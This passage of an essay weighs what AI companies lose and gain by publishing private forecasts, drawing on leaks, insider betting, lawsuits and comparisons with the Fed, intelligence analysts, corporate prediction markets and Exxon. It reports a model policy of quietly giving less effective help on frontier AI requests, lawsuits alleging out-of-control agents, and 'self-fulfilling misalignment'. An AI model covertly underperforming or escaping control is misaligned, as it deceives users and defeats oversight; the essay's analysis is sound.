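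A strict rule can also discourage employees from seeking outside criticism. Three outsiders read Aschenbrenner's document, and they might have noticed mistakes that his colleagues also made. Other employees who watched him lose his job could easily have decided not to ask outsiders for comments, whatever OpenAI's real reason was. That effect is an inference, since nobody seems to have counted how many drafts went to outsiders before and after he was fired. The cluster and the slides could have hurt OpenAI, but nothing in the case suggests that the date itself could have hurt it much.

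### The Mythos draft

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model it had finished training but not released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the draft was among close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could find online. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error and closed off access after Fortune alerted it.

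In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders." It planned to give organizations that defend against attacks early access so they could fix their software first.

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* reports that by mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%. The bank Berenberg, however, expected only incremental advances.

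It's hard to tell how investors interpreted the forecast. If they had only expected more cyberattacks, they might have bought these shares, since customers who fear attacks spend more on security. They may instead have worried that Anthropic's models would replace some of the companies' products. Either way, a few paragraphs in an unfinished blog post seem to have changed the value of several large companies, which is a fair reason for an AI company to want control over when its forecasts come out.

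But the leak seems to have done little harm to anyone's safety. The draft didn't give attackers the model or any particular weakness to exploit, and it warned defenders sooner. Anthropic also meant to publish something like it, since the draft already had a publication date. The second leak came five days after Fortune's first report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the company had accidentally released the code behind Claude Code, one of its most popular products. A competitor can learn much more from source code than from a sentence about risk.

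### Bets on company secrets

Employees can also leak a forecast by betting on it. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents means traders give the event roughly a 40% chance.

Suppose an employee knows that a model will come out this week. A contract that pays $1 if it does is profitable at any price below $1, so the employee keeps buying and pushes the price from 40 cents to 90 cents. When the model comes out, the market's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.36 (lower is better). Everyone who looked at the price got a better forecast, even without betting. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

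Insiders have probably used OpenAI's confidential information to bet on prediction markets many times. OpenAI fired one employee for doing so, according to a Wired report quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In December 2025, The Information found four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, and GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

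These accounts may not all belong to insiders. One person can open several, and with enough people betting, some newcomers will win by luck. The 13 browser accounts would be stronger evidence if Unusual Whales had also reported how many new accounts bet on the wrong date.

In the best-documented case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in May 2026 that a Google software engineer had used an internal tool labeled "Google Confidential" to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket, for a profit of about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets concerned search trends rather than AI models. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise calls this the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company, and concludes that the prosecutors'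 theory covers corporate secrets as well as government ones.

The public gets fairly little from such bets, which mostly concern launches and often come late. A warning 40 hours before a product launch is no use to a hospital or a biosecurity agency. Few employees would know in advance that a catastrophe was coming, so bets are unlikely to improve risk forecasts in the same way. Bets could also make a company's own forecasts worse, because a tester who has money on a June launch has a reason to report that the model is ready.

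Employers have mostly responded with rules about betting. OpenAI already forbids employees to use its confidential information to bet, and The Information reported that more companies were making sure their rules on trading shares also covered prediction markets. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi) cites experts who say lawyers and personnel departments should add policies and training. Kalshi will ask for employment information before it accepts some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*), but employees could get around all these measures by tipping off a friend.

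The surest way to prevent leaks is to show forecasts to fewer people. The bets give companies a clear incentive to do this, though it is an inference that they will. If each person who sees a forecast has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, showing it to 200 people gives an 18% chance of a leak, and showing it to 20 gives 2%. But if each reader also has a 1% chance of noticing a serious flaw, cutting the readers from 200 to 20 lowers the chance that anyone notices it from 87% to 18%, which would make the company's forecasts much worse.

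A company can also remove the profit from these bets by announcing its release date, because nobody can then make money from knowing it in secret. The trading cases are therefore an argument for publishing the number earlier, at least where the number is a date. They have little bearing on whether to publish the reasoning or the data, which a price doesn't reveal.

### What a forecast tells a rival

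A precise capability forecast can reveal how good a company's methods are. Anthropic explains why this matters commercially in a video for investors, which Willison transcribed. The important quantity is the company's "total effective compute", which is its physical computing power times the compute multipliers it has discovered. Rivals can roughly estimate the physical part from chip purchases and data centers, but the multipliers are secret.

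A forecast can reveal these multipliers. In the earlier made-up example of predicting a model's loss, every tenfold increase in computing power cut the avoidable part of the loss by a fifth. Suppose a rival knows this rate from its own models and knows that a company is using 10 times as much computing power as last time. The rival would expect the avoidable loss to fall by 20%. If the company publishes a forecast of a 30% fall, which would normally take about 40 times as much computing power, the rival could infer that the company has found multipliers worth about a factor of four.

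A rival can learn from a detailed forecast that there are discoveries to make and roughly how much they are worth, though not what they are. It learns much less from a vaguer one. If a company gives a 60% chance of crossing a cybersecurity threshold by June, the reason could be better methods, more chips, or a decision to train the model on hacking tasks.

Anthropic's behavior fits this distinction and suggests that companies are willing to advertise an advantage as long as nobody can measure it. Anthropic told investors that its multipliers exist and are hard to copy. It also said that Mythos had got Claude running on a new brand of chip in three days, work that used to take dozens of engineers months. But it kept its forecasts of how future models would perform out of METR's published assessment.

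Trade secret law also encourages caution. A company can lose protection if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so lawyers have a reason to mark a whole document confidential rather than separate the harmless lines from the valuable ones.

Safety knowledge can also be a competitive advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, lists several commercial reasons to keep such research private. Business customers like reliable models. A company that already knows how to comply with a strict safety law would benefit if one passed. And a company that publishes a safeguard it finds too expensive to use may be asked why it doesn't use it. The essay acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative and that lack of time may explain most unpublished work.

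The evidence from self-driving cars is firmer. In a 2025 study that the essay describes, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their company. "The data is the new gold," one said. If AI companies think the same way about incident logs, each will forecast accidents from its own small sample, and all their forecasts will be less accurate.

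### Whether rivals would speed up

Disclosure that erodes a company's lead could also speed up the AI race, which could be a problem for everyone. Kokotajlo no longer worries much about that effect, because he expects rivals to race about as hard anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

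One critic replied that American companies don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. The critic argued that Kokotajlo's proposals would leak a lot of useful information. Test results and employees' remarks would point rivals towards the right research, and impressive milestones would help them raise money. If thousands of outsiders could use a company's internal models, a rival could train its own model on the answers. The critic thought the disagreement might be about how big the speedup would be.

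Kokotajlo's position makes sense if rivals are already trying everything at once, and the critic's if they still have to choose what to try. Suppose a rival sees four equally promising lines of research, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. If it tests them one after another, it finds the right one after 7.5 months on average, and a hint about which one works cuts this to three months. If it can afford to test all four at once, it finishes in three months anyway, so the hint saves it money but no time.

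Rivals reportedly didn't know the training method behind OpenAI's o1, so at least one valuable idea was not already widely known. But company information also leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the Chinchilla results before Google DeepMind published them, and a lone hacker was able to read OpenAI's internal forum.

Anthropic evidently believed that it could speed up competitors. In June 2026 it announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison reports that the company withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Anthropic was prepared to annoy some of its most expert customers to avoid speeding up competitors, though this doesn't prove that the effect would have been large.

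Another participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo distinguished between one company disclosing on its own and every company having to disclose. These risks explain why a company won't disclose on its own, since its rivals would gain at its expense. If every company had to disclose, each would lose some secrets and learn others. The effect on safety would then depend on whether companies take more care when they are well ahead of their American competitors than when they are level with them.

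The critic worried that even a general rule could favor the wrong companies. Ideally, information would flow from the most reckless developers to the most careful ones. But careful developers may also be the best at keeping secrets, and so have the most to lose from openness. The critic also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety, but admitted that this was hard to predict.

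Most of this dispute is about methods and access to models. A rival can't learn from a published probability which line of research to pursue. The probability could help rivals raise money, if investors read "70% chance of automated research by next year" as a reason to fund the second-place company. But company leaders already make bold predictions in public, often to investors, so a carefully stated probability would probably add little to the excitement and might even reduce it.

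### Forecasts that help attackers

A detailed risk forecast can partly serve as instructions for attackers, because it shows them where to concentrate their efforts. To explain why an attack has become more likely, an analyst may have to describe which step most attackers used to fail at, how a model now helps with that step, and which safeguards fail to stop it.

Disclosing a forecast helps attackers almost entirely through the reasoning and data behind it. If a company publishes a 5% chance of a serious attack this year, attackers learn almost nothing from the number. The Mythos draft was alarming but not useful to criminals, because it described the model's capabilities only in general terms. Records of successful attempts to get around a released model's safeguards would be very useful to them, and *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that companies should keep such records private.

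The danger of publishing details is often a reason to delay them rather than withhold them permanently. Suppose defenders need 90 days to fix a weakness and attackers need 30 days to exploit it once they know about it. Publishing the details at once leaves defenders exposed for 60 days. If the company tells defenders 60 days before it tells everyone else, and nobody leaks the details, they are never exposed. Anthropic's plan to give defenders early access to Mythos followed the same logic.

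The essay also describes a risk that the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". AI models learn from public text, so a model trained on many predictions that AI systems will deceive people may become slightly more likely to do so. The risk may be too small to matter, and developers could filter such text out of their training data, which seems to have much smaller drawbacks than not publishing it.

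Early findings can also mislead the public. If a company announces every alarming test result and most turn out to be errors, people may ignore the one that isn't. This is a decent reason to spend a few weeks checking a result before publishing it. But a company can also use it as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it preliminary or hazardous, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

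### Written foresight in court

A company that writes down a forecast of harm may later have to explain why it didn't do more to prevent it. The California Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". Part of the complaint's argument relies on OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks and on statements by current and former employees, who had written of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

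In a similar earlier lawsuit, a nonprofit law group alleged that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI can still contest the allegations in both suits.

The danger of a written forecast is clearest in a negligence case, though California's suit isn't one. In a negligence case, a court may compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an internal memo gives a 5% chance that escaped agents will do $200 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million, and that a $1 million fix would have prevented it. The memo is then strong evidence that the company should have paid for the fix. Without it, the plaintiff would need experts to argue about what the company should have expected.

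Keeping the memo private doesn't solve this problem, because a court can order the company to hand it over. California says it subpoenaed OpenAI and received only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and it plainly wants the rest. The fear of lawsuits is therefore mainly a reason not to write forecasts down, even ones nobody plans to publish. That makes it more worrying than the other drawbacks of disclosure, because a company can still use forecasts it hides from rivals but can't easily discuss, check or score forecasts that nobody recorded.

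Avoiding a written forecast may not save the company money. Suppose an accident would cost it $100 million in damages, or $150 million if documents show that it expected the accident. Without a written forecast, the chance of an accident is 5% and the expected cost is $5 million. If writing the forecast leads staff to take precautions that cut the chance to 3%, the expected cost falls to $4.5 million. If the precautions cut it only to 4%, the expected cost rises to $6 million. In this example, the forecast saves the company money only if it prevents more than a third of accidents. People outside the company would prefer that it write the forecast in either case, because they bear harm that the company never pays for.

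There is clear evidence that plaintiffs use a company's warnings against it. We can only infer that companies write fewer forecasts as a result, and the closest evidence is about embarrassment rather than lawsuits. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, has said he met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Another former employee found it much harder to publish work that raised a policy problem without offering a solution. But Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, has said that the company publishes most of its research on such risks, though he conceded that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

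*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the largest AI companies want to avoid looking especially secretive but have little incentive to be very open. Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to share. The reasons could include legal risk, competition or the effort of preparing the information.

The law can also push companies to disclose more. Investors in a listed company can sue if it hid an important risk from them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Ingram 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*), so it has a reason to put warnings in writing. In the weeks before the share sale, it kept adding to the warnings in its prospectus about automated research.

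But warnings written for this purpose tend to be vague. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, and he thought the document played down the danger. A broad statement that AI could cause serious harm gives a company some protection against investor lawsuits without giving other plaintiffs a number to quote. Nobody can use such a statement to judge how well the company forecasts, because it can't turn out to be wrong.

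A bare probability is awkward in court because it is easy to quote. The reasoning behind it could do more damage if it lists precautions the company considered and rejected, but it could also be the best defense if it shows that staff took the danger seriously and chose sensibly. Incident logs show what warning signs staff could have noticed, whatever they predicted. If the California case reaches the exchange of documents, some of OpenAI's private forecasts may come out, and outsiders could score them.

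## Other institutions that forecast behind closed doors

If OpenAI's private forecasts come out in court, outsiders can score them much as researchers have scored those of a central bank, an intelligence unit, several large companies and an oil producer. Frontier AI companies have only a few years of forecasts, while some of these older records cover decades.

### The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts

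The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates, usually at eight meetings a year. Before each meeting, the Fed's staff forecast inflation and economic growth for the next year or more. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years, and after that anyone can check them.

Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that private forecasters didn't. They compared the staff's forecasts up to 1991 with three private sources, one of which was a monthly survey of about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms. They wanted to know whether private forecasters would have gained from seeing the Fed's forecast, so they estimated β in

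outcome − private forecast = α + β × (Fed forecast − private forecast)

Suppose α is zero, private forecasters expect 3% inflation and the Fed's staff expect 4%. If β is 0, the best guess is still 3%, and the Fed's forecast adds nothing. If β is 0.5, the best guess is 3.5%. If β is 1, it is 4%, and the private forecast adds nothing to the Fed's. An earlier version of the paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), typically estimated β at between 1 and 1.5 for inflation beyond the current quarter.

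Romer and Romer think the most likely explanation for the staff's advantage is that the Fed put far more resources into forecasting than even the largest private forecasters. Seeing data first probably doesn't explain it, because the staff got official statistics at most a few days early, and their forecasts were still useful when a month older than the private ones. Knowing the Fed's plans probably doesn't explain it either, because interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation much, and the staff were already ahead when forecasting one or two quarters out. If the advantage did come from greater resources, secrecy did little for the staff's accuracy and mainly kept other people's forecasts worse than they needed to be.

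The Fed's interest rate decisions seem to have revealed some of what its staff's secret inflation forecasts contained. When the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, its staff's inflation forecast was on average about a quarter of a point above private forecasts, though this estimate is fairly imprecise. Private forecasters then raised their forecasts by one or two tenths of a point. An AI company that delays a release also gives outsiders a hint about what it expects, but they have seen far fewer such decisions and have to guess the reasons.

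D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, ran a similar test on forecasts from 1992 to 2001 and found that most of the Fed's advantage had disappeared. The staff still did better at very short range, mainly on inflation. But their year-ahead inflation forecasts no longer added anything reliable to the private ones, and their year-ahead growth forecasts had become misleading. Someone who had both growth forecasts would have done best to move their estimate away from the Fed's. Beyond the current quarter, assuming that the economy would grow at its historical average rate beat both the Fed and the private forecasters.

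The Fed still had its large staff, so resources can't fully explain the earlier lead. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest two other reasons. The Fed had become more plainly committed to low inflation, and in February 1994 it began announcing its interest-rate decisions, followed later by its view of the economy. Both changes left outsiders with less to guess. The data can't show how much each change mattered. The economy had also become calmer, which made it harder for anyone to beat a simple rule.

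Throughout this period, the Fed kept each staff forecast secret for five years. So if openness closed the gap, the Fed did it by explaining its decisions, not by releasing forecasts sooner. An AI company could similarly say what would make it delay or restrict a model, without revealing the test scores it predicts. This might help less, though, because private economists work from largely the same statistics as the Fed's staff, whereas outsiders can get a company's training results only from the company.

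### When the Fed's debates became public

The Fed has taped its committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members thought the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones after five years. Researchers can therefore compare debates that members believed were private with debates they knew the public would read.

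Greenspan had told Congress that members would stop voicing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" if they expected publication. Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. But they dissented as often as before in their votes, which the Fed had published all along. If members had come to agree with Greenspan more, they should also have dissented less in votes, so the findings suggest that publication made them more guarded.

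The votes had never revealed much of the disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but disagreed in about 30% of the private discussions of short-term interest rates. *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) attributes the united front partly to the chair's unusual power over the final decision. Someone who saw only the votes would have thought the committee much more certain than it was. Outsiders who see only an AI company's verdict on a capability threshold likewise can't tell how certain the company was.

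Prat's model of experts who want to look competent predicts that publishing transcripts will make FOMC members conform, but it could also make them prepare better. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for both effects in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to count words, questions and numbers in the transcripts and to sort what members said by topic. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the more spontaneous debate about interest rates.

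A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 could be misleading, because the economy changed too. So the researchers also compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

| What members did | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers, compared with veterans |
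|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited when debating interest rates | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made when debating interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked when debating interest rates | −29% | −52% |

Newcomers also brought up a wider range of topics than veterans did in the economic discussion, which suggests that they prepared more. In the debate about interest rates, they kept to a narrower range and became less likely to dissent from Greenspan.

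To judge whether better preparation outweighed conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced the topics that other members went on to discuss. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation at least made up for the conformity. But members can influence what others discuss without being right about it. Some of the extra preparation may also have had nothing to do with publication. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by a similar amount, although that result wasn't statistically significant.

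*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates whether publication improved members' advice. It models how members chose between recommending higher and lower interest rates, using debates from 1970 to 2008. In these estimates, publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. Members dissented less, but they also suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased, which improved their advice.

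That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, since nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a drop in dissent as proof that a group's judgment has worsened.

These studies are about publishing what named people said, after a long delay. The Fed's experience suggests that even a five-year delay doesn't stop people from worrying about their reputations. An AI company's staff would have more to worry about, because rivals and plaintiffs would read the transcripts too. Nothing in these studies suggests that publishing a committee's final forecast without names would make its members conform.

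The Fed hasn't settled how open to be. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, sharply cut the committee's public statement in June 2026 and dropped its guidance about future interest rates. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh thinks financial markets have come to depend too much on what the Fed tells them. This resembles a network in which everyone listens to the person in the middle. One analyst told Rugaber that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without the guidance. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to be more open and publish its staff forecasts and transcripts sooner.

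### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies rarely score their forecasts, partly because analysts tend to write "likely" rather than "75%". Analysts in one Canadian unit, however, put numbers on most of their forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) reviewed the unit's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and had experts on each subject determine what had happened. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war in the next six months.

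The analysts did very well. On 94% of 1,514 forecasts, they gave more than a 50% chance to something that happened, or 50% or less to something that didn't. Their Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.24.

Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on questions that were difficult or important to policymakers. Events they called likely happened even more often than they said. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this with a formula that pushes each probability f away from 50%:

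t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92% and one of 25% becomes 8%. This correction reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The researchers chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably help somewhat less on new ones. An agency can still make this kind of correction in secret and with little effort if it has recorded enough numerical forecasts.

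Some of the forecasts were probably easy, since analysts partly choose what to predict. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the success. The 2014 study left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When the researchers included these with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

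A closed group can forecast very accurately, at least if it makes many forecasts and puts numbers on them. The analysts had an advantage over risk forecasters at an AI company because someone else had to act on their forecasts, whereas an AI company might have to cancel its own product if it forecasts a high risk. The study can't show how much secret information helped, because no outsiders answered the same questions.

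American researchers have come closer to testing that. US intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market in which analysts with security clearances traded on world events. At the same time, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, who had no access to secrets, forecast similar events in public. People often repeat the claim that the volunteers beat the analysts by 30%.

Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the analysts' prediction market. The method was a statistical formula that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the average away from 50%, much as the Canadian correction does. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The famous 30% figure seems to depend a lot on how the researchers combined the forecasts, so it isn't good evidence that a typical amateur is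 better than a typical analyst.

Even if the volunteers only tied the analysts, they did so without the secret reports the analysts could read. For questions like these, classified information apparently added little to what a careful person could learn from the news. Inside information would probably add more to forecasts about an AI company's next model, which the news may not cover at all until its release.

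It is also unclear whether the market's forecasts were the agencies' best. Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked analysts to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. By this measure, the market looked more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes this result. The analysts also gave their own forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate after they had read the reports. The probabilities they attributed to the reports closely tracked their own opinions, so the study may partly have measured the analysts' accuracy rather than the reports'. Anyone who tries to turn an AI company's "low" risk or "reasonable probability" into a number will have the same difficulty.

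### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies have let employees bet on the company's results in staff-only markets. The companies hope to learn things that employees would hesitate to tell a manager. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, which an earlier version of the paper names as Koch Industries (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013).

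Google opened its prediction markets to all employees and mostly asked whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford limited its markets to staff from relevant departments, who predicted weekly car sales and which new features customers would like.

Ford's prediction market for sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's own expert, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. If the market and the expert had been equally good, a difference that large would have arisen by chance about 10% of the time. Google and Koch had no official forecasts for comparison, but they had asked experts to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and the markets improved on those ranges.

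Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, as were Ford's markets on new features. At Google, people who worked on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to bet on success and made no consistent profit. Software engineers who had been at headquarters longer were less optimistic and earned more. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new employees also tended to be optimistic, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades, which can lead colleagues to make the same errors.

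The optimism bias in Google's prediction markets had disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced traders bet against it, and those who had done well traded more. The people closest to a project were poor judges of it, but Google corrected for this without telling outsiders anything. To do so, it needed staff who knew enough to disagree with the project's team and who gained by disagreeing. Ford ended its feature markets too soon for anyone to see whether the bias would disappear there too.

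The forecasts sometimes affected decisions. In one case, Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". The company changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

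An AI company could run a prediction market on whether its next model will cross a capability threshold or whether an agent will escape a test this quarter, but secrecy would make this harder. Google's markets covered more than 60% of its quarterly goals but left out projects too sensitive to show to all employees, and a frontier AI company would probably consider its most important forecasts too sensitive as well. The company could let only the few people with clearance trade, but a handful of biased traders could then move the price more easily. Such a market may still work, since Ford's restricted sales market did well.

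Accuracy also didn't guarantee that the markets survived. Information Transfer Economics (2015), a blog, relays a comment by the economist Robin Hanson that the companies in the study discontinued theirs. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google later started a new one. Neither source gives the companies' reasons for stopping. Managers may have found the markets too much trouble, or they may have disliked seeing their projects' chances on the company's home page.

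### Exxon's climate projections

Accurate private forecasts don't guarantee honest public statements. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the global warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on how they were compared. On average the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what academic and government scientists projected.

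During much of this time, the company publicly emphasized how uncertain climate science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, but its public statements gave people a much weaker impression of the danger than its own scientists' projections would have.

Suppose a company's scientists give a harm a 90% chance, while its advertisements persuade readers that the chance is 50%. If the harm occurs, the scientists get a Brier score of 0.01 and the readers get 0.25. An auditor who checked only the scientists' forecasts would rate the company very highly. The auditor would have to compare the private forecast with the public statement to notice the problem. METR could make this comparison with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, where the two differed much less.

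The Exxon case provides little evidence on whether secrecy makes forecasts more accurate, since Exxon's scientists also published some of their projections in scientific journals. Their methods and results were much like those of other scientists. Governments could therefore get good forecasts without Exxon's help, yet many people still believed the doubts raised about them. Outsiders depend more on AI companies than they did on Exxon, because no university has its own version of an unreleased frontier model.

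Unlike Exxon's leaders, the leaders of AI companies often warn publicly that their products could be catastrophic, and investors sometimes like to hear how powerful the technology is. So an AI company may be tempted to exaggerate what its models will be able to do while playing down the chance that its safeguards will fail. A reader can't correct for both by assuming the truth is always worse than the company says.

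### How AI forecasts differ

These institutions could learn from their mistakes because they made similar forecasts repeatedly. The Canadian unit produced more than 200 scorable forecasts a year, and Ford's sales-forecasting market got new results every week. A frontier AI company releases only a few major models a year and may have no catastrophes against which to score its forecasts.

Suppose a company's forecasters say 80% when they should say 60%. The company would need about 36 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. A unit that makes three a month would have enough after a year, but a company that makes four a year, one for each major model, would need nine years. It could learn faster by also forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as failed tests and minor incidents.

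AI is also changing quickly, so old lessons may stop applying. The Fed's staff lost much of their advantage when the economy and the Fed's own policies changed, and those changes took years. Google's traders became less biased while answering the same kinds of questions each quarter, but an AI company may have replaced both its models and its tests before it finds out how good its last forecasts were. Publishing forecasts after a long delay is also less useful when AI changes this fast. On the Fed's schedule, AI companies would now be publishing their forecasts from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Those would help historians but be of little use to a regulator deciding how to handle a model due next month.

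Financial incentives matter most for risk forecasts. The Fed's staff and the Canadian analysts had careers to think about, but their employers had no sales that depended on the forecasts. Ford did, and this gave it a reason to want accurate forecasts, because overestimating demand would leave it with unsold cars. An AI company has a similar reason to want accurate forecasts of test scores, since a wrong one can waste an expensive training run. Its risk forecasts are more like Exxon's projections, because an alarming one could reduce the company's sales even if it is correct.

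## Outside review and required disclosure

Researchers did not compare Exxon's old climate projections with the temperatures that followed until 2023. A reviewer who can read an AI company's private forecasts can compare them with its public statements within months. Some new laws give regulators partial access to the same information. Most of these arrangements have existed for about a year or less, so there is little evidence yet on whether they improve forecasts.

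Without outside review or required disclosure, outsiders have little information. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and the companies averaged 32% on its questions about risks. The index measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company could score well by publishing a forecast that turns out badly wrong, though outsiders could at least see that it was wrong.

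### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic probably has the most detailed arrangement for outside review. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because binding thresholds had put pressure on its findings, it promised regular risk reports. It committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, wording that Mowshowitz highlighted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

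Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current terms. It took effect on 8 July, and Cotra still described it as the latest version in early November. In a full review, Anthropic sends the report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to its board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning holds up, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The reviewer can publish any criticism, but not confidential details. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there.

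Such a review could catch errors that Anthropic's staff all share, and the reviewers could tell the public if the published version sounds more confident than the private one. But Anthropic has to arrange one on its own initiative only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and is redacted so heavily that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The second condition gives Anthropic a reason to publish more, because it can avoid the requirement by redacting less.

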